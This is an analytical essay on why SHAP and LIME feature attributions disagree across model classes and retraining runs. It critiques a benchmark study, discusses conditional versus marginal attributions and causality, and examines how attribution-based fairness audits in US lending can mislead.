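Thackshanaramana's main evidence that model class matters more than retraining is a controlled experiment on 20 datasets. The models in each comparison had the same training and test data. Pairs of XGBoost models with different random seeds had an average rank correlation of 1.000 (standard deviation 0.000). XGBoost and logistic regression had an average rank correlation of 0.369 and a disagreement rate of 61.9%. Thackshanaramana concludes that the gap is due entirely to model class, not training variance.

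A simpler explanation for the perfect correlation is that the two XGBoost models were almost certainly identical, and TreeSHAP gives the same result each time it explains the same model. Thackshanaramana used default settings, and the XGBoost documentation gives a default of 1 for the share of training cases used and for each setting that controls the share of features. Every tree therefore uses all the training data and considers every feature, so changing the seed has no effect. Pairs of logistic regressions also had correlations of 1.000, probably for the same reason.

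The experiment therefore compared the difference between classes against a baseline of zero variation. Ordinary retraining uses new data, and many analysts set XGBoost to sample cases or features at random, which can change which of two correlated features a tree splits on. The reported effect size, a Cohen's $d$ of 2.78, has the same problem because it divides the difference of 0.631 by a standard deviation pooled from the two groups, one of which had a standard deviation of zero.

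The main benchmark has a better baseline because its tree ensembles came from four different programs. As in the same-split experiment, all the models for a given dataset and seed were tested on the same cases. In the benchmark, the gap between tree-tree and tree-linear pairs is 0.261, less than half the gap in the same-split experiment.

Neural networks also show why the baseline matters, since pairs of them had a disagreement rate of 34.4% even though both models belonged to the same class. For two models from different classes, a fairer baseline is the average correlation within those classes. The table shows this calculation for Thackshanaramana's three-way comparison.

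| Classes compared | Average correlation within the two classes | Correlation across them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and linear | 0.772 | 0.525 | 0.247 |
| Linear and neural | 0.690 | 0.509 | 0.181 |
| Tree and neural | 0.635 | 0.509 | 0.126 |

### Different settings for different classes

Part of these gaps may still come from how the analyst computed the explanations. In the main benchmark, Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree ensembles and KernelSHAP for the logistic regressions, so the explanation method changed along with the model class. Thackshanaramana does not report the background data or the output scale for either method.

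If TreeSHAP was run without background data, it probably used its path-dependent version, whereas KernelSHAP computes marginal attributions. As shown earlier, this difference alone can change which feature ranks first when features are correlated.

The output scale can also change which feature ranks first, even for a single logistic regression. Suppose the model gives an applicant log-odds of 0, which is a 50% chance of default, and the background data contain three borrowers. One differs from the applicant only in the outside risk score and has log-odds of −6. The other two differ only in card balance and have log-odds of −2. On the log-odds scale, the outside score gets a credit of $6/3=2$ and the balance gets $2\times2/3\approx1.33$. On the probability scale, the outside score gets about 17 percentage points and the balance about 25. The ranking changes because lowering the log-odds from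 0 to −2 cuts the probability by about 38 percentage points, while lowering them further to −6 cuts it by only about 12 more.

Mismatched scales cannot be the main reason for the gap if Thackshanaramana kept SHAP's default outputs for trees, which are log-odds for XGBoost and probabilities for the random forest. The logistic regression's attributions must then have been on the same scale as the random forest's (if they were in probabilities) or XGBoost's (if they were in log-odds). Its correlation was low with both, at 0.398 with the random forest, the lowest of any pair, and 0.425 with XGBoost.

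KernelSHAP's default limit of ten features per explanation in recent versions could matter more. Eighteen of the 24 datasets have more than ten features. If the limit applied, each explanation of the logistic regression on those datasets would have assigned zero to all but ten features at most. Such explanations can also be unstable. When Hwang and colleagues used the limit to repeatedly explain the same neural networks on a heart dataset with 278 features, two runs typically shared only about five of their ten features, and the top feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs of runs. The limit might therefore explain part of the especially low tree-linear correlation that Thackshanaramana found on datasets with many features.

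### How much of the gap model class explains

Noise in KernelSHAP probably explains only part of the gap. The average correlation between the linear models' explanations was 0.79. If the noise in those explanations was independent, it would multiply the correlation between a linear model and a noise-free tree ensemble by no less than about $\sqrt{0.79}\approx0.89$. Multiplying the average of 0.676 for pairs of tree ensembles by 0.89 gives 0.60, still well above the 0.415 observed for tree-linear pairs. This estimate would understate the effect of noise if KernelSHAP used the same random samples for all the linear models, because their explanations would then share errors.

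Two other comparisons avoid the switch between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP. The first, between linear models and neural networks, found a gap of 0.181. TreeSHAP does not work on either class, so Thackshanaramana probably used KernelSHAP for both. The second used LIME for every model and found a gap of 0.078, which probably underestimates the gap for SHAP.

The statistics also make the size of the effect look more certain than it is. Thackshanaramana gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.257 to 0.265 for the gap in the main benchmark. The paper gets such a narrow interval by treating all the comparisons as independent, but the four tree-linear comparisons for each case use the same explanation of the logistic regression, so an error in that explanation affects all four.

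Thackshanaramana also fitted a statistical model that lets the average correlation differ between datasets, and the effect of model class remained significant. However, that model assumes the effect is equally large on every dataset. The direction of the difference is much better supported, because the difference was significant on 23 of the 24 datasets.

Accuracy is harder to separate from model class, because the logistic regressions were about three percentage points less accurate than the tree ensembles. Some of the extra disagreement between classes over which features to credit may come from this difference, and a tree ensemble with the same error rate as the logistic regressions might disagree with the better ensembles just as much. Whether to count this as an effect of class depends on the question. If a linear model is less accurate because it cannot represent an interaction, its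 lower accuracy results from its class. But a bank choosing between two equally accurate models needs to know how much their explanations would differ, and the benchmark does not show that.

The evidence supports a real difference between trees and linear models, probably between 0.08 (from LIME) and 0.26 (from the main benchmark) in average rank correlation, but not the 0.63 from the same-split experiment.

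### An experiment that would isolate model class

A better experiment would start by computing exact marginal attributions for every model. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so one program could evaluate all of them for trees, linear models and networks. Hwang and colleagues also used the same explanation methods for every class, so that differences between methods could not distort the comparison. They computed attributions for the original features, before the software splits a category such as occupation into many yes-or-no columns. For larger datasets, the interventional version of TreeSHAP gives marginal attributions for trees, and the formula $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$ gives them for a logistic regression's log-odds.

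Researchers should use the same background data to explain every model, ideally the whole training set or at least several thousand cases. They should explain log-odds for every model, then repeat the analysis with probabilities to see whether the choice of scale matters.

Within each class, the models have to vary as they would in practice. Researchers could draw many random samples of the training data and fit every type of model to each sample, with new seeds and separately tuned settings. For neural networks, the starting weights and the order of the data should also vary, which Apicella and colleagues describe as standard parts of training rather than incidental noise. The key comparison is between a pair of tree ensembles and a pair made up of one tree ensemble and one linear model, with the two models in each pair trained on different samples. Both pairs have the same variation in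 the data, but only the second also has a change of class. Pairs of linear models would provide the other half of the baseline.

The models also need similar accuracy, so the researchers may have to leave out datasets where one model class is clearly worse. For each pair of models, they would compare explanations only for people whose two predicted probabilities are close, say within two percentage points. They should not require the predictions to match on the artificial cases made by filling in unknown features. Model class affects marginal attributions partly through differences on those cases, and two models that matched on them too would have nearly the same attributions whatever their class.

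To check whether the attribution method itself creates differences in attributions, researchers could train a tree ensemble to reproduce a logistic regression's log-odds on both real and artificial cases. If the ensemble matches the log-odds closely, the two models' attributions should be nearly the same, except for features that are almost tied in importance. A large difference would point to a fault in the method or its settings.

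The analysis should calculate one gap per dataset and base its confidence interval on how much the gaps vary across datasets. Along with the rank correlation, it should report the share of people whose top feature changes when a model is retrained within the same class, and the share whose top feature changes when the model class changes.

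## Whether one of the competing explanations is correct

Some researchers treat disagreement between models as a reason to distrust explanations. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), for example, notes that two models can explain the same prediction differently and asks how far anyone can rely on such explanations. In steps, the argument is:

1. A decision has one set of reasons.
2. Two models reach the same decision.
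3. Their explanations give different reasons.
4. Therefore at least one explanation is wrong, or the choice between them is arbitrary.

In Thackshanaramana's example from the COMPAS data, XGBoost and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but prior convictions get the most credit in XGBoost (38%) and age gets the most in the logistic regression (42%).

### Two models, one decision

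The argument uses the word "decision" in two senses. If "decision" means an outcome, such as a high-risk rating, step 1 is false. Two judges can dismiss the same appeal, one because it arrived late and the other because the evidence was weak, and both can report their reasons accurately. Two models can likewise give the same rating based on different features, and the explanations of both can be correct.

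If "decision" instead means the particular occasion when a court or bank ran a model and acted on the result, step 1 is more plausible but step 2 is false, because only one model was used and the other model's attribution explains a prediction that nobody acted on.

The two attributions are therefore compatible, since prior convictions can contribute most to XGBoost's score while age contributes most to the logistic regression's. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's predictive behaviour. By that standard, two models that behave differently should usually have different explanations, and a method that always gave them the same one would be suspect.

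An attribution can still be an inaccurate account of its own model. Thackshanaramana calls both COMPAS explanations "mathematically correct", but that is true only if the software computed each one properly. An analyst can check this by recomputing the attribution for the same model, but not by comparing it with another model's.

Step 1 is doubtful even for a single model. In the earlier loan example, the missed payment's attribution fell from 23 points to none when the comparison borrower had missed a payment too. Both attributions are correct, because each explains the difference from a different borrower. Attributions also depend on the method. Sundararajan and Najmi describe some Shapley methods that keep the model fixed and others that retrain it on every subset of the features. Results from the retraining methods describe the training procedure as well as the model in use.

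### When the choice of model is arbitrary

A bank can therefore explain a refusal by explaining the model it used, but the applicant can reply that the bank might just as well have used the other model. If the bank chose the tree ensemble only out of habit, then habit is also the only reason it cited an outside risk score rather than the applicant's card balance.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes this kind of complaint about medical predictions. Equally accurate models can put the same patient at low, medium or high risk, so the patient's treatment may depend on which model the hospital happened to choose. The refused applicant has a weaker complaint, because both models refuse the loan and only the reason depends on which model the lender chose.

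An arbitrary choice of model does not make the reason for a decision false. Some courts assign cases to judges at random, and the assigned judge's reasons are still the reasons for the judgment. But the applicant can also ask why the bank uses this model, and attributions don't show that. Black and colleagues point out that developers can consider other values when several models are equally accurate. A bank might choose the logistic regression because its staff can check the arithmetic, a reason that has nothing to do with the applicant.

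How arbitrary the choice is depends on why the models perform equally well. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) distinguishes three causes. Statistical multiplicity comes from limited data and shrinks as the data grow. Lending probably has a lot of it because defaults are hard to predict, and Rudin and colleagues report that researchers have proved in specific cases that noisy outcomes tend to produce many models of similar accuracy. Structural multiplicity remains no matter how much data the bank collects. For example, if two agencies always supply the same record, a model can use either. Procedural multiplicity comes from the practitioner's decisions, such as insisting on a linear model even though the features interact, and the bank can be asked to defend those decisions.

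Sometimes one model can be preferred simply because it is more accurate, as XGBoost was compared with the logistic regression in Thackshanaramana's benchmark.

### Three questions about the same numbers

People read attributions as answers to different questions. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model computed. A risk analyst may want to know what predicts default in the data, whichever model the bank uses. Someone trying to prevent defaults needs to know what causes them.

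The simulation by Biecek and colleagues shows how the answers can differ, because its true equation is known:

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{3x_1+x_2}{5}\right)+\text{noise}$$

Every pair of features has a correlation of 0.9, and the random forest also used $x_3$, which is not in the equation. Whether that was a mistake depends on the question being asked.

| Question | Is it right to credit $x_3$? |
|---|---|
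| What did the forest compute? | Yes, because the forest uses $x_3$. |
| What predicts the outcome in the data? | Partly. $x_3$ predicts well on its own but adds nothing once $x_1$ and $x_2$ are known. |
| What causes the outcome? | No. Changing $x_3$ alone leaves the outcome as it was. |

For example, for the sum $3x_1+x_2$ alone, when all three features equal 1 and their averages are 0, the marginal attributions are 3, 1 and 0. The conditional attributions are about 1.46, 1.31 and 1.23. Here $x_3$ gets nearly a third of the credit because someone who knows only that $x_3=1$ expects the sum to be 3.6, close to its actual value of 4.

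### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither kind of attribution is better in general. Marginal attributions are true to the model because they give no credit to features the model ignores, while conditional attributions are true to the data because they reflect how the features vary together.

One of their examples is a linear model trained on US health survey data to predict death within five years. The model did not use body mass index, so changing that input could not change the prediction, but conditional attribution still gave the feature some credit. That credit would mislead someone who wants to know what the model computed.

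Chen and colleagues recommend marginal attributions for loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the top-ranked. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. However, this follows from the arithmetic, because replacing a feature with its average in a logistic regression lowers the log-odds by exactly its marginal attribution, so no other order can lower them faster.

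They recommend conditional attributions for scientific discovery. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, chosen at random, and trained a lasso model. Ranking the genes by conditional attribution recovered more of the 40, because it gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped.

Changing the model can have the same effect as changing the attribution method. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, marginal attributions did about as well as conditional attributions had for the lasso. The elastic net took seconds to tune and fit, while the main step in estimating the conditional attributions took six hours. A scientist may therefore have good reason to prefer one model's explanation even if another model predicts equally well.

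The original argument is much stronger when the question is what predicts the outcome, because that question has one right answer. Let $f_0$ be the true share of people with given features who default. Its exact conditional attributions depend only on the population. If two models' conditional attributions differ, at least one model's attributions must differ from those of $f_0$, and that model is wrong about the data to that extent.

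A model's accuracy limits how wrong its explanation can be. Miroshnikov and colleagues proved that a model's conditional attributions are no further from those of $f_0$ than its scores are from $f_0$, in root-mean-square terms. Suppose that the lowest possible Brier score is 0.200 and two models both reach 0.210. The excess of 0.010 is the average squared difference between a model's probabilities and the true ones, so the root-mean-square difference is $\sqrt{0.010}=0.1$, or 10 percentage points. Each model's list of attributions can be up to 10 points from the correct list, and the two lists can be up to 20 points apart. The bound therefore allows the models to have different top features, even though both are within 5% of the best possible score.

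### Attributions and causes

Neither kind of attribution establishes what causes the outcome. Chen and colleagues chose the 40 genes that cause the outcome in their simulation, and conditional attribution also credits genes that merely correlate with those 40. In a real study, the ranking would be a list of candidates for further experiments.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, illustrate the problem with a university that predicts students' performance from test scores. Suppose that performance depends on test scores ($x_1$) with weight $\beta_1$ and on school quality ($x_2$) with weight $\beta_2$. A linear model that sees only the test scores will on average learn the weight

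$$b_1=\beta_1+\beta_2\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_1,x_2)}{\operatorname{Var}(x_1)}.$$

If both true weights are 1, the variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, the model learns a weight of 1.5 on test scores. The attribution to test scores correctly describes the model and how well test scores predict performance when nothing else is known. But as an estimate of the effect of whatever the test measures, it is 50% too large. A university that interpreted it as that effect could mistake a student's poor schooling for a lack of ability.

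More data of the same kind cannot determine which of two causal accounts is correct if both fit all the observations equally well. Mukundan and colleagues add that a penalty on the weights may select one model without providing evidence that its account is true. This applies to the ridge and lasso penalties discussed earlier.

Experiments can help, but correlation makes them harder too. Caraker and colleagues consider an experiment to find which of two correlated features has the larger effect. If changing one feature also tends to move the other, the number of observations needed grows in proportion to $1/(1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation that remains during the experiment. At $\rho=0.9$, the experiment needs 100 times as many observations as one that changes one feature without moving the other.

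### Why one ranking cannot fit every model

Instead of choosing between two explanations, an auditor might look for one ranking of the features that suits every good model. The main theorem in Caraker and colleagues' paper rules this out in many cases. It concerns three properties of a ranking:

- *Faithful*: it never puts feature B above feature A if the model gives A more credit.
- *Stable*: it is the same for every model.
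- *Complete*: it decides every pair of features, with no ties.

If two models put some pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can have all three properties.

For one COMPAS defendant in Thackshanaramana's paper, XGBoost gives prior convictions more credit than age (38% against 24%), while the logistic regression gives age more credit than prior convictions (42% against 29%). A complete ranking must put one of these two features first, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable therefore contradicts one of the models.

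The definition of "faithful" above is weaker than the one Caraker and colleagues give, which requires the ranking to put A above B whenever the model does. Under their definition, a stable ranking must put each feature above the other, so faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness. Completeness matters only under the weaker definition, which permits ties.

The proof assumes that two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, so the main task is to show that such models exist. One of Caraker and colleagues' arguments uses symmetry. If exchanging two features would leave the population's statistics unchanged, then exchanging the two inputs in any model that credits the first feature more produces another model with the same expected error and the opposite order. The argument is sound if the model class contains this second model, as is generally true for linear models,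 tree ensembles and neural networks, but real features are rarely interchangeable.

For linear models, a direct calculation covers features that are not interchangeable. Let the outcome be $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ plus noise, where each feature has a variance of 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. Moving an amount $\delta$ of weight from $x_1$ to $x_2$ changes the prediction by $\delta(x_2-x_1)$, which adds $2\delta^2(1-\rho)$ to the average squared error. To reverse the order, $\delta$ must exceed half the difference between the weights, so the cost of a reversal is just over

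$$\tfrac12(\beta_1-\beta_2)^2(1-\rho).$$

Suppose an outcome depends linearly on two standardized features with weights of 1.1 and 0.9, the features have a correlation of 0.9, and the noise has a variance of 1. A model that ranks the features in the wrong order can then have a mean squared error only about 0.002, or 0.2%, higher than the best model's. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the smallest increase is 5%. Whether models with opposite orders count as equally good therefore depends on how similar the two features' effects are, how strongly the features correlate and how large a margin the analyst allows.

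Caraker and colleagues also report that rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. They overstate the problem by calling it inescapable for any standard training method with correlated features, because that conclusion again depends on the features being interchangeable. Their simulations do not establish how different two effects must be before their order becomes reliable. At a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, the order reverses in 48% of comparisons in one table and in none in another.

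The theorem doesn't show that any model's own ranking is wrong, and Caraker and colleagues say it is not a criticism of SHAP. They distinguish explaining what one model learned from explaining what a class of models tends to learn. A single complete ranking cannot do both when the models disagree. One solution is to allow ties, for instance by averaging over many models.

Conditional attributions do not avoid the problem either. Two accurate models may give two features almost equal conditional attributions but rank them in opposite orders. Such a small reversal violates the theorem's requirements just as a large one does, although it would hardly matter to an analyst who looked at the values as well as the ranks.

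### Different models as complementary views

Another response to disagreement is that each model reveals something different about the data. *Position* (2024) recommends comparing models of similar performance to see whether the data have one clear description or several. Biecek and colleagues similarly present their four models as four different stories about the same data.

Thackshanaramana rejects the view that the differing explanations are complementary, based on a test with five models. For each case, Thackshanaramana averaged the rank correlations between the attributions of four models, then checked whether the fifth agreed with them. The fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time when the average was above 0.7 and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana argues that complementary views would differ about equally across all cases, and that disagreement concentrated in some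 cases looks more like a lottery.

But the test shows only that disagreement is uneven, which we would also expect if the explanations were complementary views. For instance, an interaction can make the attributions of a tree ensemble and a linear model differ more for some applicants than for others, and that pattern is informative. Thackshanaramana's main finding, that disagreement depends on model class, is also evidence of a pattern. Thackshanaramana concedes that the disagreement might be informative to someone choosing between two models for a particular dataset.

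A better objection comes from Biecek and colleagues' own simulation. All four models explained the same share of the variance in the test data (72.9%), and their errors tended to fall on the same cases, so neither measure could be used to tell which model was closest to the truth. A single equation generated the data, so the barely overlapping confidence intervals for the models' curves are not evidence of four correct findings. The linear model came close to the true 3-to-1 ratio between $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the neural network showed a rising and falling effect of $x_3$ that is not in the equation.

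Good models can therefore describe the data differently even when only one description is correct. When the data contain two copies of the same credit record, more than one description is correct, because a model can use either copy equally well. In the simulation, the features are not exact copies, and a flexible model would be able to recover the equation with enough data. An analyst can try to distinguish these cases by retraining the models on larger samples. If their explanations converge, the earlier disagreement came from limited data. If they do not, the features may be redundant, or one of the model classes may be unable to represent the true relationship.

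## Fairness audits that read feature attributions

Even if an attribution correctly describes the model in use, it may be poor evidence about discrimination. The simplest audit based on attributions ranks the features and looks for a protected characteristic, such as sex, or a proxy for it. The auditor concludes that the model discriminates if that feature ranks high and that it does not if the feature ranks low.

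US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means that a seemingly neutral practice leads to worse results for one group without an adequate business reason. A ranking of features is more relevant to disparate treatment, but it can mislead an auditor about both.

### When a high rank misleads

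A nonzero marginal attribution to sex is evidence of disparate treatment, because it means the score depends on sex for at least some inputs. A nonzero conditional attribution does not provide this evidence, because it can be nonzero even when the model ignores sex.

A model can rely heavily on sex without producing worse outcomes for women. Suppose women's credit scores are 10 points lower than men's on average, but women repay as often as men who score 10 points higher. A model that adds 10 points to every woman's score can approve both groups at the same rate. If the background data contain equal numbers of men and women, sex has an attribution of +5 for every woman and −5 for every man, which could put it near the top of the ranking. Without sex as an input, the model would approve fewer women. An auditor who took the high rank as a sign of unequal approval rates would be wrong, though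 the lender might still face a claim of disparate treatment for using sex at all.

A high rank for a proxy is harder still to interpret. An outside risk score may be correlated with race and also predict default well. The size of the score's attribution doesn't show whether the lender has a good enough reason to use it, because that depends on the business and the alternatives.

### When a low rank misleads

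A model can also disadvantage a group without any single feature standing out. If ten features each carry a little information about race, and each lowers one group's scores by a point, the group's scores fall by ten points in total, but the features may all rank far from the top.

Small attributions also matter near the cut-off. If being a woman lowers an applicant's score by two points, sex may rank far below income and debt. But it decides the outcome for every woman who would otherwise have cleared the cut-off by less than two points.

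Averaging attributions can hide an effect completely. In the example with the 10-point adjustment, the attributions to sex are +5 and −5, so their average over all applicants is zero. Analysts usually avoid this by averaging absolute values, but the resulting ranking doesn't show which group gains.

### The same decisions with different verdicts

Two models from an earlier example show how poorly a ranking of features can reflect a model's outcomes. One multiplies two features, $x_1x_2$, and the other adds them with different weights, $3x_1+x_2-3.5$. The two models agree on the label for each of the four possible inputs. Let $x_1$ be 1 for applicants with a high income and 0 for the rest, and let $x_2$ be 1 for men and 0 for women. Half of the applicants have a high income, half are men, and income is independent of sex. Both models approve only men with a high income.

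| Applicant | Decision by both models | Larger attribution, product model | Larger attribution, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, high income | approved | tie | income |
| Woman, high income | refused | sex | income |
| Man, low income | refused | income | income |
| Woman, low income | refused | tie | income |

Half of the men and none of the women get a loan, yet in the linear model, sex ranks below income for every applicant. An auditor who flags a model when sex is the top feature for a woman who was refused a loan would flag the product model and clear the linear one.

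An audit of outcomes cannot separate the two models in this way. A common measure is the *adverse impact ratio*, the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the comparison group. Here it is 0/0.5 = 0 for both models. The calculation uses only each applicant's group and decision, so two models that make the same decisions must have the same ratio. They must also have the same differences between groups in approval rates and error rates, although calculating error rates also requires knowing whether people repaid.

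This guarantee does not cover measures that use scores. The *standardized mean difference* is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the product model, men average 0.5 and women 0, with a standard deviation of 0.43, so the measure is 1.15. In the linear model, men average −1 and women −2, with a standard deviation of 1.58, so it is 0.63. Lenders use both this measure and the adverse impact ratio, but only the adverse impact ratio is certain to be the same for two models that make the same decisions.

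The models must also agree on everyone in the audit. If they agree on only 95% of applicants, the other 5% may be mostly women whom one model approves and the other refuses, and the two models will then have different gaps between men's and women's approval rates.

### The Adult income data

Thackshanaramana gives a real example using the Adult dataset, a set of US census records that is a standard test for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Thackshanaramana took 200 people to whom XGBoost and a logistic regression gave the same label and compared the two models' top three features for each person. For 199 of the 200 (99.5%), at least one of the three features differed.

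| Model | Features that it consistently credited most |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | marital status, relationship, occupation |
| Logistic regression | years of education, sex, age |

Thackshanaramana points out that an audit would flag a possible effect of sex if it used the logistic regression's explanation but not if it used XGBoost's. Both models predict the same labels for these 200 people, so the difference between men and women in predicted high earners is also the same.

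However, clearing the XGBoost model would be a mistake, because its second-ranked feature, "relationship", is a nearly direct proxy for a married person's sex. The feature describes a person's position in the household, and its values include "husband" and "wife". An auditor who searches the list for the word "sex" would miss it. Switching a husband's recorded sex and checking whether the prediction changes might not reveal the problem either, since the model could still infer his sex from "relationship".

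The verdict also depends on which characteristics the auditor checks for. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main US law against discrimination in lending, covers age and marital status as well as sex. If a lender used these models, an auditor checking for every characteristic the law covers would find at least one in the top three features for either model. The verdicts conflict only if the auditor checks for sex alone.

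How the software coded the categories might explain part of the difference between the models. Programs often number categories in alphabetical order, which would put "husband" at one end of the scale and "wife" at the other. A tree can separate both ends from the middle, but a logistic regression has one weight for the whole scale, so it must push its predictions for husbands and wives in opposite directions even if their incomes are similar. It may then use other features, including sex, to compensate. If this happened, giving each category its own column could change the logistic regression's top three features.

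The example is also weak evidence of how the two models would compare in a full audit. Thackshanaramana selected the 200 people because the models agreed on them, so the equal gap between men and women results from that selection. Across the whole dataset, the models may predict high incomes for different shares of women, and an outcome test would show any such difference.

Still, the case illustrates a general problem, that a firm can choose which explanation an auditor sees by choosing its model.

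### Retraining as a coin flip

Audits can also reach conflicting verdicts on models of the same class. Caraker and colleagues apply their theorem about rankings to audits for proxies. Suppose postcode is a proxy for race and income is not, but the two features are correlated and about equally important on average over many training runs. An auditor examines one trained model and flags it if postcode outranks income. According to the theorem, the chance of a flag is about one half, so audits of two separately trained models reach opposite conclusions about half the time.

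The proof covers features with equal average importance, but the theorem's stated condition is looser. For an audit of a single model, the condition allows any average difference too small to be statistically significant. Let $\Delta$ be the proxy's average lead in importance over the other feature and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that lead between training runs. If the lead is roughly normally distributed, the chance of a flag is $\Phi(\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

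| Average lead of the proxy, $\Delta/\sigma$ | Chance that one audit flags it | Chance that two audits disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 12% |

All four rows satisfy the condition at the usual 5% significance level, but only in the first are the two orders equally likely. Caraker and colleagues illustrate the theorem with postcode and income bracket, which they say often have a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 in lending data. They roughly estimate that a 15% difference between the two features' effects is enough to settle the order at a correlation of 0.7, but that the difference has to be about 40% at 0.8.

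The more important limit is that the randomness comes from training. Two auditors who compute exact attributions for the same trained model, with the same background data, get the same ranking. Retraining, however, produces a different model. Caraker and colleagues describe a case in which postcode falls from third place to eighth after retraining. They conclude that the audit depends on the random seed and not on the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute, but the retrained model may rely less on postcode, in which case both audits could be right.

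Caraker and colleagues calculate that with three protected characteristics, each with its own unstable proxy, a single audit gets all three rankings right only one time in eight. This calculation assumes that the three results are independent and that each ranking has a right answer. But if two features are equally important on average, neither order is correct for the training method as a whole.

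The result matters to an auditor who wants to approve a training method or a series of models. A lender that retrains its model every few months cannot assume that last year's audit applies to the current version. A regulator that trains its own copy of the lender's model cannot expect the same feature ranking. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over many trained models. The averages describe the training method more reliably, but they may not describe the one model that makes the decisions.

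Some of the randomness also comes from the rule for flagging a model. If postcode and income each receive about 30% of the credit, give or take 3 points between runs, a rule that flags the model when postcode ranks above income would often give different results on different runs. A rule that flags it when postcode receives more than 20% of the credit would give the same result almost every time.

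### How lenders test for discrimination

US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades, mostly out of public view. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about this testing. Every interviewee who worked at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a team dedicated to it, though the methods varied widely.

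Many institutions first rate each model's risk, and models that approve or price loans get the closest review. Reviewers then remove protected characteristics from the input features, ask whether each remaining feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and check whether it is highly correlated with a protected characteristic. A former regulator said that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists, with red for features that no model may use and yellow for those that need more analysis.

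The riskiest models also go through a test of outcomes, often with the adverse impact ratio or the standardized mean difference. One lawyer's institution instead compares the default rate a model predicts for each group with the group's past rate, and considers the model low-risk if it does not make the disparities worse. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally lack records of applicants' race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses.

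None of these steps requires feature attributions. The review of inputs gives the same result whichever model the lender later trains, so it would catch "relationship" in the Adult data for both XGBoost and the logistic regression. The approval-rate test gives the same result for any two models that make the same decisions. Disagreement between explanations is therefore less of a threat to these lenders' basic audits than to an audit based only on attributions.

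The model's class matters more after a test finds a disparity. Many interviewees said they would then look for a *less discriminatory algorithm*, a model that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Most used *drop-one analysis*, in which they remove one feature, retrain the model and measure the disparity again, repeating this for each feature. A few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2% of the original. Removing a feature may reduce the disparity in a logistic regression but not in a tree ensemble that can recover the same information from a combination of other features.

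Black and colleagues also found serious weaknesses in the practice. Tests of credit models mostly covered race and sex, so a lender might never measure outcomes by age or marital status. Many institutions did not let the people who built the models see the test results. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Some lenders rejected any alternative model that performed even slightly worse. One lawyer's firm often skipped the statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data. Their sample included no small institutions or state regulators, and the interviewees may have described their programs too favorably.

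### Removing features linked to a disparity

If attributions identified the features that cause a disparity, removing those features should reduce it. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a study by Stanford University and the research organization FinRegLab, tested this idea on consumer loans. Seven technology companies applied their own tools to a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and models that some of the companies had built. They listed the ten features that contributed most to disparities, and four companies then proposed less discriminatory alternatives.

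Two of the proposals were to drop the features most closely related to the disparities, but they differed in which features to drop and how many. Neither made the models significantly fairer, and both made the models' predictions significantly worse.

Tools that searched automatically through many versions of a model did much better. The research team's tool trained models to minimize a weighted sum of prediction error and the standardized mean difference. Changing the weight produced a range of models to choose from. Another tool tried many combinations of features and settings without using any data on protected groups, and a separate team then compared the fairness of the results. The improvements carried over to new data with a different mix of applicants. No single tool was best for every type of model and measure of disparity.

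The evidence against dropping features comes from only two proposals, and the researchers did not test every way to reduce disparities. But there is a simple reason to expect the same result elsewhere. Suppose a linear score adds two features with weights of 1. Each has a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and women average 0.5 lower on both. The gap between the average scores of men and women is 1.0, and each feature accounts for half of it. If the lender drops the first feature and retrains the model, the weight of the second rises to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The gap shrinks by only 5%, to 1.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the mean squared error rises by 0.19.

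Both attributions in this example are correct. The first feature accounted for half of the gap in the original model, but its attribution does not predict how a model retrained without that feature will behave. Drop-one analysis avoids part of this problem because it measures the disparity after each retraining. It still cannot find improvements that require changing several features or settings at once, and several of the lenders' staff told Black and colleagues that it no longer works for complex models.

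### Discrimination law at the end of 2026

The legal case for testing outcomes has weakened in the United States. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed Regulation B, which implements the ECOA. In *12 CFR Part 1002*, it removed the "effects test", the regulation's basis for disparate-impact claims, and stated that the ECOA does not recognize such claims. The rule took effect on July 21. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that in August the Federal Trade Commission also ended its enforcement of disparate-impact claims.

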